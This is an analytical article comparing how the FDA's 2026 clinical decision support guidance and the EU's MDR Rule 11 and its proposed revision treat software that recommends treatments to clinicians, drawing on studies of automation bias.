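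Even a small, separate script that extracts the EGFR mutation from a VCF file and passes it to the recommendation software would be a device function, because the FDA regards identifying mutations in sequencing data as analysis of a pattern under Criterion 1. The recommendation software might still qualify as non-device software, but the company would need to comply with device law for the script or obtain the result from someone else's authorised test.

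The EGFR example also requires that the patient's cancer be the condition for which the test was clinically validated, and that the drugs be approved for use with that test. A participant in the 2022 webinar asked about software that matches treatments to test results, including for uses outside a drug's approved labelling. O'Leary replied that the question raised "some interesting challenges" and invited the participant to write to the agency. Oncologists often prescribe drugs for unapproved uses, so many developers of cancer software will have the same question.

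### What changed from the 2022 text

The FDA made modest changes to Criterion 1. It added the contrast with routine vital signs and now describes signal acquisition systems as measuring, for example, in a continuous, near-continuous or streaming way. Gonzalez and Newberger considered the new language more a clarification than a change, because the 2022 guidance already recognised a continuum between single and continuous samples. FDA officials agreed at the March town hall that the updates did not fundamentally change how the agency understands the criterion.

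The old text, which Innolitics keeps online as *2017 FDA Guidance* (2022), described sampling frequency as "an important consideration" in distinguishing medical information from a pattern. The 2026 guidance drops that sentence but keeps the examples based on frequency, so the deletion does little to help developers.

Criterion 2 changed more. In 2022 the FDA limited medical information about a patient to the type that "normally is, and generally can be, communicated" in a clinical conversation. The information's relevance to the decision also had to be well understood and accepted. Covington noted that people had previously read "medical information" broadly, and Gonzalez and Newberger found it unclear what clinicians normally tell each other or their patients. The law firm Cooley (2023) warned that the limit could exclude software that collects useful data from sources doctors tend to overlook.

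Under the 2026 text, such information "may generally be communicated" in a clinical conversation, but whether clinicians commonly discuss it no longer determines if it qualifies. Information they rarely mention can qualify if accepted sources support its relevance to patient care and the reader can properly understand it in context. A developer can now defend an unfamiliar laboratory marker with published evidence, without showing that doctors discuss it.

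The looser reading has limits. Suppose a company uses a model to find that an unusual combination of routine results predicts which patients will respond to a drug. Each result is ordinary medical information, but the software may still fail Criterion 2 if no accepted source supports using the combination. The looser reading also doesn't help software that uses images, signals or patterns, however good the evidence. At the March town hall, the FDA considered software that analyses a short voice recording and makes recommendations about mental health. A peer-reviewed clinical study had validated the software, but the FDA said it would probably fail both criteria.

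### Data format and risk

The voice example illustrates the common objection that the input tests depend more on the format of the data than on the danger to the patient. A program that ranks chemotherapy drugs from a diagnosis and a database of studies can be outside device law. A program that analyzes a month of glucose monitor readings and suggests that the doctor discuss breakfast with the patient is a device, although a mistake would usually do far less harm.

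Cooley raised a version of this objection to the 2022 text, arguing that the FDA's definitions "exclude virtually all CDS functions that analyze continuous monitoring data", as well as those that use DNA sequencing or track medical information over time. The FDA had pointed out that some such products might have no medical purpose and so fall outside the device definition. Cooley replied that an exclusion for decision support would be unnecessary if it helped only products that were never devices.

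The FDA's 2019 draft guidance would have given risk a larger role by sorting software with a risk framework from the International Medical Device Regulators Forum, a group of national regulators. The agency dropped this approach in 2022, and the current guidance mentions the framework only as further reading.

Congress wrote the input test into the statute, which names images, signals and patterns, so the FDA cannot replace it with a general assessment of risk. Risk still matters elsewhere in the law, both in the Class III exception to the exclusion and in the device classes, where a low-risk function that fails Criterion 1 may face only light requirements.

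The format of the data is a partial guide to whether a clinician can catch a mistake. An oncologist can compare a named EGFR mutation with a drug's label in a minute or two, but cannot realistically check a program's reading of thousands of variants. A family doctor may be unable to judge whether software has measured a shadow on a scan correctly. When software interprets raw data, its errors enter before the clinician sees anything familiar. Australia has a similar rule. According to *Traffic Light Coding System for Engaging With AI in Surgery*, decision support software there cannot be exempt if it directly processes or analyses a medical image or a signal from another medical device.

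This reply is persuasive for scans, waveforms and variant files, but weaker for repeated readings already in the patient's record. A doctor can check a chart of a day's hourly oxygen levels to see whether the software has described them fairly, and Criterion 4 already requires that the health care professional be able to review the basis for a recommendation. The Australian condition, as that article gives it, mentions images and signals but does not separately exclude patterns.

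The FDA's examples suggest that software is rarely a device because of its inputs alone. Of the 23 device examples that fail Criterion 1, 19 also fail Criterion 3 or 4. The four exceptions are the VCF program, a program that generates an ECG waveform and two that analyse images. But the input tests have mattered more since January 2026, because the FDA's enforcement discretion for single recommendations covers only software that meets the other criteria. The program that estimates the size of a heart attack from successive troponin readings fails Criterion 3 because it gives a specific diagnostic output. It might have qualified for that discretion with different inputs, but the repeated readings rule it out. They would also keep it a device even if its maker replaced the estimate with a list of options.

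## US tests of what the software tells the clinician

Software whose inputs satisfy Criteria 1 and 2 can still be a device because of its output. Under Criterion 3, the software must support or provide recommendations to a health care professional about preventing, diagnosing or treating a disease. Under Criterion 4, the maker must intend that the professional can independently review the basis for those recommendations, so that the professional does not rely primarily on the software.

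Neither criterion tests whether the advice is right, so a ranking of drugs can meet or fail them regardless of its quality. The FDA recommends that developers describe their validation studies to the health care professional, but it does not review those studies before a product that falls outside device law goes on sale.

### Options, rankings and directives

The FDA interprets Criterion 3 as covering software that gives a health care professional information and options to "enhance, inform and/or influence" a decision, without replacing or directing the professional's judgement. A software function does not meet the criterion if it provides "a specific preventive, diagnostic, or treatment output or directive".

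Software is most likely to meet Criterion 3 if it gives the clinician a list of options, which it may rank. In one of the FDA's examples, software takes a diagnosis of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm, from a heart monitor report and produces a prioritised list of treatments. This meets the criterion even though the top treatment is in effect the software's choice. A list of next steps also qualifies. For a patient whose radiology report mentions low bone density, these might include bone scans, exercise or a specialist referral.

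The FDA accepts some outputs that guide the HCP more strongly than a list of options would. Software may identify the class of over-the-counter allergy drug likely to help a patient most and list only drugs in that class. It may also warn an HCP not to prescribe a non-selective beta blocker to a patient with asthma, or advise cancelling a duplicate test. The FDA does not explain why these outputs are not directives. Plausibly, it is because most of them apply a familiar rule to a plain fact in the record and leave the rest of the treatment plan to the HCP.

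Most of the example programs that fail Criterion 3 answer a larger question for the clinician. One uses a radiologist's score from the head scan of a suspected stroke patient to identify whether the clinician should start a specific drug. Another assesses the likelihood that a patient has been poisoned by the heart drug digoxin and indicates the antidote for those at high risk. A program can fail even when its wording is mild, as does one that finds a "possible" heart rhythm irregularity and recommends follow-up testing.

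### When only one option is appropriate

The 2022 guidance was awkward for developers whose software followed a clinical guideline with one clear answer. They seemed to have to offer a list of options for every scenario, even if only one made clinical sense, according to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026).

Since January 2026, the FDA has not intended to enforce device requirements for a software function that gives a single recommendation because only one option is clinically appropriate, provided the function otherwise meets all the criteria. The function still fails Criterion 3, so it is still legally a device. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) can mislead on this point because it says that software with a single recommendation "can be considered non-device CDS". Covington describes the change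 as enforcement discretion, as do Gonzalez and Newberger, and the FDA's text supports them.

The policy also leaves Criterion 4 in place, so a program that recommends one antibiotic must show the basis for its recommendation as fully as a program that lists five.

Covington notes that the FDA does not say how a developer should decide that only one option is "clinically appropriate". The closest the FDA comes is an example in which software that suggests diagnoses from symptoms, vital signs and laboratory values may present a single diagnosis when the alternatives are "highly improbable". In another example, software assigns a patient with chronic low back pain to either conservative management or referral to a spine surgeon. Medicine offers both pathways, so the test seems to be whether only one suits this patient. A careful developer would record the evidence that rules out the alternatives,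 and would show both drugs when two are equally suitable.

The FDA also applies the policy to risk scores, which is slightly odd because a probability is not a treatment option. The FDA's main example is a function that predicts future cardiovascular events from a patient's weight, smoking history, blood pressure and level of brain natriuretic peptide, a hormone that rises when the heart is under strain. The FDA does not intend to enforce device requirements against this function, but it does intend to oversee the function if it predicts an event in the next 24 hours or also uses genetic variants with no established relevance to the recommendation.

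Gonzalez and Newberger found it unclear how far ahead a prediction must look to qualify. The FDA's other examples narrow the range a little:

| Prediction | FDA's stated intention |
|---|---|
| Future cardiovascular events, no period given | Not to enforce |
| Death or complications 90 days and one year after a lung transplant | Not to enforce |
| Cardiovascular event in the next 24 hours | To oversee |
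| Death during surgery or the hospital stay, from near real-time measurements | To oversee |
| Hospital admission for heart failure, from daily readings, no period given | To oversee |

It is unclear whether the FDA would treat a prediction that a patient will return to hospital within 30 days as time-critical. The heart failure example suggests that it might, because the FDA treats that prediction as time-critical even though the readings arrive only once a day. How the HCP will use the score probably matters more than the number of days. A score that informs a discussion at the next appointment is easier to defend than one that prompts a telephone call the same afternoon.

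### Advice for patients

Software that gives recommendations to patients or caregivers fails Criterion 3, no matter how well it explains them. The FDA's example is a program that helps a diabetic patient calculate an insulin dose from food intake, blood glucose and planned exercise.

Health care professionals (HCPs) include nurses, pharmacists, dentists, social workers and technologists as well as doctors. A company can therefore sell non-device software to a pharmacy, but if it also shows the same screen to the pharmacy's customers, it adds a device function.

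The FDA's drafts before 2022 proposed enforcement discretion for some decision support software aimed at patients. The agency left this out of the 2022 guidance, and Covington found that the 2026 revision did not restore it. Other FDA policies still exempt some low-risk patient software from enforcement.

### What the HCP must be able to review

The FDA recommends several disclosures for meeting Criterion 4, most of which can appear in either the software or its labelling. Developers may take another approach if it still lets the healthcare professional independently review the basis for the software's recommendations, and some may need usability tests to find out whether it does.

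The developer should first state the software's purpose, the healthcare professionals who will use it and the patients it covers. The intended user also determines how much explanation is enough, since an oncologist can assess a trial report that a social worker could not.

The developer should then identify the medical information the software needs and explain how to obtain it, why it is relevant and how good the data must be. In one FDA example, software suggests follow-up for patients with chronic lung disease based on their age and daily steps. It shows the health care professional both figures, the date of the measurement and how it collects the information.

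The clinician should also get a plain-language description of the method behind the recommendations, such as a meta-analysis of clinical studies, an expert panel, a statistical model or machine learning. The FDA wants enough detail for the intended user to understand the basis for the recommendations, which can include the logic of the method.

The developer should also describe the data on which the method is based, so that HCPs can judge whether the people in it resemble their own patients. HCPs should be able to see whether the developer tested the software on data not used to build it. The description should give the results of validation studies and identify any groups of patients for whom performance is untested or varies widely.

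The last disclosure concerns the individual patient. The software's output should show the relevant facts about the patient and any data that are missing, corrupted or unexpected. In the FDA's kidney failure example, the software shows how the patient's details match the criteria in the practice guidelines and whether any expected information was absent from the record. The step-counting program reports how many days have no data.

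A large training dataset does not make up for missing disclosures. In one of the failing examples, the developer trained an algorithm on 100,000 cases from 10 clinical sites to suggest follow-up options after a mammogram. The labelling states the purpose, the user and the patient population, but the HCP cannot tell which information from the record the software considers, whether the development and validation data were independent, or which variables most influenced the recommendation. The FDA therefore counts the software as a device.

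Developers have long found Criterion 4 difficult. Gonzalez and Newberger wrote that the 2022 disclosure requirements seemed "virtually impossible to meet", especially for a company with trade secrets. In the 2026 text, the FDA asks for a summary of the general approach and tells developers to put the facts most relevant to the decision first, to avoid information overload. It still expects adequate background in plain language, whether or not the software is proprietary.

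*From "assistant" to "autonomous"* argues that large language models fail Criterion 4 because the true basis of an answer is a long series of word probabilities that no clinician can inspect. If a model explains its answer, that explanation is also generated output. The article adds that the model may invent a citation or cite a real source that does not support the claim.

The first part of this argument probably overstates what Criterion 4 requires. The FDA names machine learning among the acceptable approaches, and it asks for a description that the HCP can understand, not a trace of every calculation. If a model recommends a drug and displays the guideline passage that recommends it, an HCP can check the advice without knowing how the model found the passage. Misleading citations are a more serious problem, because the HCP is then reviewing a basis that does not exist.

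### The cancer and depression programs

The FDA describes two programs, one for cancer and one for depression, that rank authorised treatments for a patient by analysing a database of clinical studies. Neither is for urgent use, and in both examples the FDA assumes that the HCP has the time and training to assess the studies. Only the cancer program meets Criterion 4, because the two differ in what they disclose.

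| What the HCP receives | Cancer drugs | Depression treatments |
|---|---|---|
| Intended use, user and patient population | Yes | Yes |
| Patient information that the software used | Yes | Yes |
| How the developer selected the studies | Yes | Not stated |
| Summary of each study's strength | Yes | Not stated |
| Full study reports | Clearly identified | Not available |
| Studies that best match this patient | Yes | No |
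| Drug warnings and contraindications | Yes | No |

The summary of a study's strength includes the number of patients, the outcomes measured, and whether the researchers randomised the patients and had a comparison group. With these details, an oncologist might notice that the top-ranked drug is first because of one small trial in much younger patients. A psychiatrist using the depression program would see only that one treatment ranked above another.

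The depression program's maker could probably fix it without changing the ranking, by providing the reports, marking the closest studies and adding the label warnings. The FDA bases its conclusion on the gaps "taken together", so it is unclear whether filling only one would be enough.

The examples also leave unclear whether a developer must give doctors access to the full reports or only cite them. The FDA faults the depression program because the full reports are not "made available", but it describes the cancer program's reports only as "clearly identified". Many journals charge for their articles, so a doctor who follows a reference may have to pay to read it. A developer would be safer arranging access to the reports than only listing their titles.

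### Why urgent uses fail

In the FDA's view, software for a critical, time-sensitive task does not meet Criterion 4, because the health care professional is unlikely to have time to review the basis of the recommendation. Good documentation cannot solve this, because a nurse who hears a sepsis alarm has to act before reading any validation data that comes with it.

The FDA connects this to automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on suggestions from an automated system. The bias can lead a health care professional to follow wrong advice, or to miss a problem because the software didn't flag it. The FDA says the bias increases when a situation requires urgent action. The agency also considers how automated the software is, so a developer whose program fills in an order for the doctor to sign is likely to face more questions than one whose program displays a list.

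The 2022 guidance excluded time-critical software under Criterion 3. The 2026 text moves this exclusion to Criterion 4, although several of its examples of urgent software still fail both criteria. Gonzalez and Newberger thought the move changed nothing in practice, since such software was already a device. It does make the single-recommendation policy easier to apply, because that policy waives only the requirement to offer options and so cannot help urgent software, which now fails Criterion 4.

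The FDA gives stroke triage, suspected heart attacks and alerts about low blood glucose as examples of time-critical uses, but it offers no general definition. Covington traces this omission back to the 2022 text. Not every safety warning counts as time-critical. Software that flags low potassium when a doctor prescribes digoxin can qualify as non-device software, perhaps because the doctor can check a potassium result in seconds.

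Cooley criticised the evidence behind the policy, noting that physicians make urgent decisions throughout their work and that the FDA supports its concern about automation bias with a single 2004 paper from an aeronautics conference. In the experiment reported in *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts estimated whether the share of tumour cells in a sample was above or below 25%, with and without time pressure. In 38 of 560 assessments with AI support, or about 7%, they abandoned a correct judgement for the AI's wrong one. Time pressure did not change that rate, but it appeared to make the resulting errors larger. This supports part of the FDA's position, though the comparison is purely descriptive.

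### Whether clinicians catch bad advice

Criterion 4 works as a safeguard only if clinicians who can review the basis for a recommendation do so and notice when the recommendation is wrong. The law does not require developers to prove that clinicians do this, because the criterion concerns what the software is intended to enable. Researchers have used several methods to test whether they do.

The closest test of source-linked advice is by Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*. They built CORA, a system that searches guidelines, textbooks and case reports before answering a question, then cites what it found. Forty-six physicians in dermatology, from 21 countries, each answered 16 questions unaided. After each question, they saw CORA's answer and sources, rated whether the sources supported that answer, and could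 change their own answer.

With CORA's help, the physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right answers to wrong ones. In 48 cases, the physician had started with the right answer and CORA's was wrong. Physicians kept their own answer in 23 of the 25 of these cases where no source seemed to support CORA, but in only 8 of the 23 where at least one source did.

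Reviewing the basis therefore worked when the sources looked weak, but not when they looked convincing. The numbers are small. The researchers also did not assign supportive citations at random, so a physician who already found CORA's answer persuasive may have judged its sources more generously. But the researchers had every physician assess the sources, and in a clinic many would probably look at them less carefully or not at all.

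In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues tested how deliberately wrong AI advice affected physicians' diagnoses. They ran a randomised trial in Pakistan from June to August 2025 with 44 physicians. All had completed 20 hours of training that included how to evaluate AI output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases, and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o as well as conventional resources. Half the physicians received the model's unmodified recommendations, and the other half received recommendations in which the researchers had inserted errors for three of the six cases.

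| Measure | Unmodified advice | Advice with errors | Adjusted difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | 14.0 points |
| Correct first-choice diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | 18.3 points |

Three physicians who did not know the group assignments scored the reasoning. The averages include the three cases without errors, so the loss on the flawed cases was probably larger than the average loss. Participants could choose whether to consult the model, and NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70% in each group did.

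The trial had no group without AI, so some of the gap may come from good advice helping one group rather than bad advice harming the other. Still, these physicians had training, other resources and more than twelve minutes for each case, so automation bias evidently also occurs outside the urgent decisions that the FDA excludes.

These results fit older work. In 2023, Jabbour and colleagues published a randomised study of 457 clinicians in *JAMA*. According to *From model failure to system harm*, the clinicians' diagnoses were 11.3 percentage points less accurate when the AI was systematically biased, and image-based explanations did not significantly help. Experience protects clinicians only a little. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI product. When the suggestion was wrong, the share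 of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers, and from 82.3% to 45.5% among the most experienced.

Other trials found much less harm. In a randomised trial reported in *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), adopting a wrong AI output caused an error in only 12 of 5,264 observations (0.2%), mainly because the model was rarely wrong. It gave an incorrect prediction in 120 observations, and about a tenth of those led to such an error.

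*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial with real patients. The researchers looked for signs that doctors were copying the chatbot's assessments, but could not reliably distinguish the notes of doctors who had its help from those of doctors who did not. Diagnoses, test orders and treatment plans did not differ significantly either. These results are somewhat reassuring about everyday practice, but the researchers did not plant errors, so the trial provides little evidence about whether the doctors would have caught one.

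Clinicians can also ignore good advice. *AI Consilium* (2026) reviews a randomised trial by Goh and colleagues in which access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve physicians' diagnostic reasoning, although the model performed strongly on its own. In a later trial by Everett and colleagues, AI did improve physicians' diagnoses, but physicians working with AI were not automatically better than the AI alone. In Chanda and colleagues' study, physicians who started with a wrong answer adopted CORA's correct one only 64.3% of the time.

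Disclosure still seems worth requiring because it helped Chanda's physicians reject badly supported answers, but it is a weak defence against a wrong answer with a plausible source. Goodman and Morgan (2026) argue in *After FDA's pivot on clinical AI, we need AI safety research* that making outputs explainable and traceable is not enough, and that researchers need to find out how much information to give clinicians, when, and in what form. A hospital that buys such software could run its own small test by giving staff some cases with wrong recommendations and counting how many they catch.

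### The dispute over the FDA's authority

The statute does not mention automation bias, urgency or the number of options. In February 2023 the Clinical Decision Support Coalition, an industry group, petitioned the FDA to withdraw the 2022 guidance. *Industry group petitions FDA to withdraw CDS guidance* (Al-Faruque, 2023) reports the coalition's argument that the agency was making an "end run around" the Cures Act and regulating the practice of medicine, which belongs to the states. In the coalition's view, if software is transparent enough for doctors to reach their own conclusions, any mistake they make is a matter for state medical boards.

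The coalition wanted the FDA to accept single recommendations and to stop treating urgency as an automatic bar, MedTech Dive reported. In July 2023, Barbara Evans, a law professor at the University of Florida, filed a second petition on First Amendment grounds, according to BioWorld's *FDA's guidance for clinical decision support draws second request for withdrawal*. Scott Gottlieb, a former FDA commissioner, warned that the agency's approach could keep useful AI tools out of electronic medical records, according to RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals. But Bayesian Health, which makes sepsis detection software, and the Mayo Clinic thought the clarity was helpful, MedTech Dive reported.

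The critics have a good case on single recommendations. The FDA appeared to rely heavily on the plural word "recommendations" in the statute, and Covington notes that many people thought this went beyond what Congress intended. A single recommendation with a clear source may also be easier to review than a list of ten. The FDA has a stronger case on urgency, because a maker can hardly intend an HCP to review the basis of advice when there is no time to do it. But excluding all urgent advice goes further than that reasoning requires, since an HCP can check some of it at a glance.

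In its 2026 revision, the FDA gave the critics much of what they wanted on single recommendations. Covington observes, however, that the agency has not changed its interpretation of the statute on that point and has kept its overall approach to urgent software. The maker of a sepsis alarm must therefore go through device regulation or be ready to defend its own reading of the law.

Others worry that the revision frees too much software from FDA oversight. Goodman and Morgan expect many generative AI tools to reach clinics without the FDA authorisation they would probably have needed before. Gonzalez and Newberger considered some of the FDA's earlier oversight too conservative, but warned that risk scores and likely diagnoses could endanger patients if nobody has validated them properly. That concern applies to the cardiovascular example, because the developer should tell the doctor how it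 validated the software, but the FDA does not plan to check that validation before sale.

It is hard to say how many products the change affects. Covington did not see the change as a fundamental deregulatory shift, and noted that the guidance does not directly address AI. A chatbot for doctors would still have to meet Criterion 4, and the FDA has not explained how one could.

The FDA issued the revision without first asking for public comment (Arnold & Porter, *FDA "Cuts Red Tape" on Clinical Decision Support Software*, 2026). The agency said the changes would give developers more flexibility and predictability (Al-Faruque, *FDA relaxes oversight of general wellness devices, CDS software*, 2026). Anyone can comment on the guidance at any time, but Covington cautions that the FDA may not act on comments until it next revises the document.

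When the FDA announced its August 2026 discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI, it asked the public for views on risk assessment, evaluation before sale and monitoring afterwards. The paper had drawn more than 500 comments by November, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that groups representing health care providers are pressing the FDA to hold developers responsible for the safety and performance of these devices. They argue that developers are best equipped to evaluate the tools, but Criterion 4 leaves much of that work to the individual clinician.

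## EU tests for device status and risk class

Software that meets all four US criteria is outside US device law, but its developer has to assess it separately for the EU. Most of the questions in that assessment come from MDCG 2019-11, guidance that the Medical Device Coordination Group published in October 2019 and revised in June 2025. It covers whether software is a medical device and, if so, which risk class it belongs to.

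### The steps for deciding device status

The group's flowchart has five steps. The developer first checks that the product is software, which the group defines as a set of instructions that processes input data and creates output data. The second step is to check whether the software only operates or influences another device. A program that runs a laboratory analyser, for example, has no medical purpose of its own, so it counts as part of the analyser or as an accessory. Neither step is likely to decide the status of software that recommends treatments. That depends on the other three steps, which cover what the software does with data, whom it benefits and whether its purpose is medical.

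Software is not a medical device if it only stores, archives or transmits data, or only performs a "simple search", which the group describes as retrieving records by matching their metadata to search criteria. For example, a library catalogue that finds every article with the keyword "asthma" is not a device. A search is no longer simple if it contributes to a medical purpose, as a search that uses natural language processing might. A program that reads a patient's notes and retrieves the trials most relevant to her treatment probably does more than a simple search.

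Software that analyses, interprets, calculates or modifies medical information can be a device if it does so for a medical purpose. Sharpening an image so that it suggests an action to the user meets this test, but changing the image for appearance or compatibility generally does not.

The developer next considers whether the software is for the benefit of individual patients. The group excludes scientific literature, medical atlases, templates, registers, software that only aggregates population data, and generic treatment pathways from this category. Software that only displays a hospital's pneumonia pathway on a ward computer is therefore excluded, because it shows every doctor the same document. If the software also reads a patient's age, blood pressure and kidney function and marks her place on the pathway, it is for that patient's benefit.

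The same distinction applies to rankings of drugs. A table of lung cancer drugs ranked by average survival is generic, but it stops being generic if the software reorders it for the patient whose record is open. The manufacturer's intended use is what counts, even though a doctor may well consult the generic table with one patient in mind.

Finally, the software must have one of the medical purposes in Article 2(1) of the MDR. Invoicing, staff planning and word processing do not qualify, but recommending a treatment clearly does. The group's examples of devices include software in an electronic health record that analyses a patient's test results, history and symptoms, then recommends therapies and warns of drug interactions.

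### When the diagnostics regulation applies

Some software that passes these steps falls under a separate law, Regulation (EU) 2017/746 (IVDR), which covers in vitro diagnostics (IVDs) such as blood tests. The group gives three steps for choosing between the two regulations.

The developer first checks whether the software provides a kind of information listed in the IVDR, such as a person's predisposition to a disease, the likely response to a treatment, or information for defining or monitoring treatment. If it does, the developer checks where the software's data come from. The IVDR applies if all the data come from IVDs. If the software combines IVD data with data from other medical devices, the developer must weigh the sources by their significance to the intended purpose. The IVDR applies if the IVD data substantially drive that purpose, and otherwise the MDR applies.

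The FDA's example of software that matches lung cancer drugs to an EGFR mutation would probably fall under the IVDR, at least if the laboratory's mutation result is the only patient data it uses. It is harder to tell whether the IVDR covers a program that estimates the risk of prostate cancer from an ultrasound, the patient's age and laboratory results. One laboratory result can affect the estimate more than all the other inputs combined, so counting the inputs will not answer the question.

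The IVDR has its own classification rules, with classes from A to D. The Commission has proposed no changes to those rules, according to Solicitors Journal's *EU moves to reset medical devices regulation*. The proposed reform of the MDR's Rule 11 therefore would not help a developer whose software falls under the IVDR.

### No exemption for advice that a clinician can check

The EU tests do not depend on whether a clinician can review the basis for a recommendation. In the US, fuller disclosure can take a program outside device law, as with the FDA's cancer and depression programs. In the EU, fuller disclosure might help with certification, but the software would still be a device. In *Snitem and Philips France*, the Court of Justice treated prescribing software as a device even though a doctor made the final decision.

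The EU steps also have no equivalent of Criterion 1. US law separates a program that reads a named EGFR mutation from one that reads a file of genetic variants, but both would be devices in the EU. EU developers don't have to work out when repeated measurements become a pattern or how urgent a decision must be to count as time-critical, but many more of them need a notified body.

Professional review can still affect the risk class, because the coordination group considers how much weight the software's information carries in the clinical decision.

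### The current Rule 11

Rule 11 is in Annex VIII of the MDR. The version in force sets these classes:

| Software | Class |
|---|---|
| Gives information for diagnostic or treatment decisions | IIa |
| Same, where the decisions may cause serious deterioration of health or surgery | IIb |
| Same, where the decisions may cause death or irreversible deterioration | III |
| Monitors physiological processes | IIa |
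| Monitors vital signs whose changes could mean immediate danger | IIb |
| All other software | I |

A treatment recommender therefore starts in class IIa. Under the Medical Device Coordination Group's interpretation, little software falls in the last row, class I. The group considers all medical device software to provide information for diagnostic or treatment decisions, including software that estimates the risk of a future disease. The monitoring rows are for software intended only for monitoring.

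The law firm Gleiss Lutz concludes that almost no medical device software is in class I under the current wording. Another law firm, Osborne Clarke, notes that many products have ended up in a higher class than expected, often IIa or IIb. The Johner Institute, a consultancy, warns that the rule could further weaken Europe's ability to innovate.

The boundaries between the higher classes are less clear. Almost any treatment decision "may cause" death in some patient. An ordinary antibiotic can trigger a fatal allergic reaction, so a strict reader could put nearly every treatment recommender in class III. The group avoids this by raising the class only if decisions based on incorrect information from the software are "reasonably likely" to have an impact that may cause the harm. That phrase appears in the group's non-binding guidance but not in Rule 11. A notified body that gives it little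 weight could reasonably reach a higher class than the developer did. Osborne Clarke reports that a recent evaluation of the regulations found that people interpret the classification rules differently, particularly for software and borderline products.

Two general rules in Annex VIII can raise the class further. If several rules or parts of a rule apply to a device, the strictest prevails, so a company that sells one program for choosing both hay fever and leukaemia drugs should expect the class that leukaemia requires. Software that drives or influences a hardware device must be in at least the same class as the hardware. In the group's example, software that controls a skin scanner and analyses the images for melanoma is in class III because it diagnoses cancer, although the scanner is in class IIa.

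### The international grid behind the rule

The group explains that the EU introduced Rule 11 partly to mirror a 2014 framework from the International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF). The framework sorts software by how serious the patient's situation is and how much the decision relies on the software's information.

A situation is critical if accurate or timely treatment is vital to avoid death or lasting serious harm. It is serious if treatment matters for avoiding unnecessary interventions or long-term damage. Serious conditions are usually less dangerous and less urgent than critical ones. Non-serious situations include minor chronic illnesses that progress slowly and need only minor treatment.

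The weight of the information also has three levels. Information that *treats or diagnoses* leads to an immediate or near-term action. COCIR's *Targeted revision of EU MDR Rule 11 for medical device software* (2026) defines the other two levels. It is a position paper from the European trade association for medical imaging, radiotherapy and health IT companies. Information that *drives* clinical management guides the next diagnostic or treatment step, for instance by supporting the safe use of a medicine. Information that *informs* clinical management sets out options or brings relevant facts together, without triggering an immediate or near-term action.

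The coordination group converts the IMDRF categories into EU classes:

| Patient's situation | Treats or diagnoses | Drives clinical management | Informs clinical management |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | III | IIb | IIa |
| Serious | IIb | IIa | IIa |
| Non-serious | IIa | IIa | IIa |

The group offers this grid as a useful indication and notes that it leaves out class I software. The grid often assigns a lower risk class than the wording of Rule 11 would, which mentions only the harm a decision could cause and not how important the software's information is.

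### Two treatment recommenders on the grid

One of the FDA's examples of software that is not a device ranks approved chemotherapy drugs for a cancer patient. Cancer is generally a critical situation, and the ranking seems to drive clinical management because it guides the oncologist's choice of the next treatment. This puts the program in class IIb in the EU. Prof Valmed, the decision support tool that received a CE mark in 2025, is also in class IIb.

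The developer could argue for class IIa, because the program presents options and the oncologist has time to consider them. But software that informs decisions must not trigger near-term action, and chemotherapy may well begin soon after the oncologist's choice. A strict notified body could argue for class III, since a bad ranking might lead to a death and Rule 11 does not mention driving or informing. Class IIb is the most likely result, but the developer would be wise to discuss it with a notified body before planning its clinical evidence.

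The second example is a program that tells a pharmacist which class of over-the-counter allergy drug would probably help a patient most. Hay fever is non-serious, so the program is in class IIa whether its advice drives or informs the pharmacist's decision. The class would rise if the maker extended the program to severe allergic reactions, which can kill within minutes.

Both programs can fall outside device law in the US if they meet all the criteria, but in the EU both need review by a notified body. That seems like a lot of scrutiny, especially for the allergy program, whose advice a pharmacist can check against the packet.

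### The Commission's proposed Rule 11

The European Commission proposed a new Rule 11 on 16 December 2025 as part of a wider revision of the medical device laws, the *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (COM(2025) 1023). RAPS reported that a Commission official described the aim as matching the class of software more closely to clinical risk and avoiding up-classification.

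The opening clause covers software whose output "confers a clinical benefit" and serves a medical purpose, such as predicting, diagnosing or treating a disease or condition. Such software is in class I unless an exception applies. This lowers the starting point for treatment advice, which is currently class IIa.

The exceptions depend on what the maker intends the output for:

| Class | Situations and uses |
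|---|---|
| III | A critical situation, with a risk of causing death or irreversible deterioration |
| IIb | A serious situation, with a risk of causing serious deterioration or surgery |
| IIb | Driving clinical management in a critical situation |
| IIa | A non-serious situation |
| IIa | Driving clinical management in a serious situation |
| IIa | Informing clinical management in a critical or serious situation |

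The new wording would replace the current test, which is based on the harm a decision may cause, with one that starts from the patient's situation. It would also give legal force to the terms "drive" and "inform", which now matter only through guidance. Monitoring software would no longer have a separate provision and would follow the same rule as other software.

The added phrase "confers a clinical benefit" is puzzling because, read literally, it lets a maker avoid Rule 11 by claiming no clinical benefit. The software would then fall under Rule 13, which puts all remaining active devices in class I, so less useful software would be regulated more lightly. This exception is probably narrow, because the MDR's definition of clinical benefit includes a positive effect on patient management. COCIR wants the phrase deleted because it thinks the wording suggests that Rule 11 also covers accessories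 that drive hardware, which other rules already classify.

### Whether class I would become the norm

Lawyers disagree about the proposal's effect. Baker McKenzie's *The EU's 2025 proposal to simplify the medical and in vitro diagnostic* (2025) lists software among the products that would move to lower classes, and describes the end of notified body assessment as the key benefit for devices that move down. The article in Solicitors Journal instead predicts that almost all medical device software will remain in class IIa or above, even in non-serious situations.

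Industry groups support the aim of putting more software in class I but have doubts about the wording. AESGP (2026), which represents makers of self-care products, welcomed a default class I pathway but warned that the text must not make class I "unattainable in practice". The German digital association Bitkom (2026) appreciated the aim and asked for clarification of Rule 11. COCIR concluded that class I appears impossible under the proposed rule.

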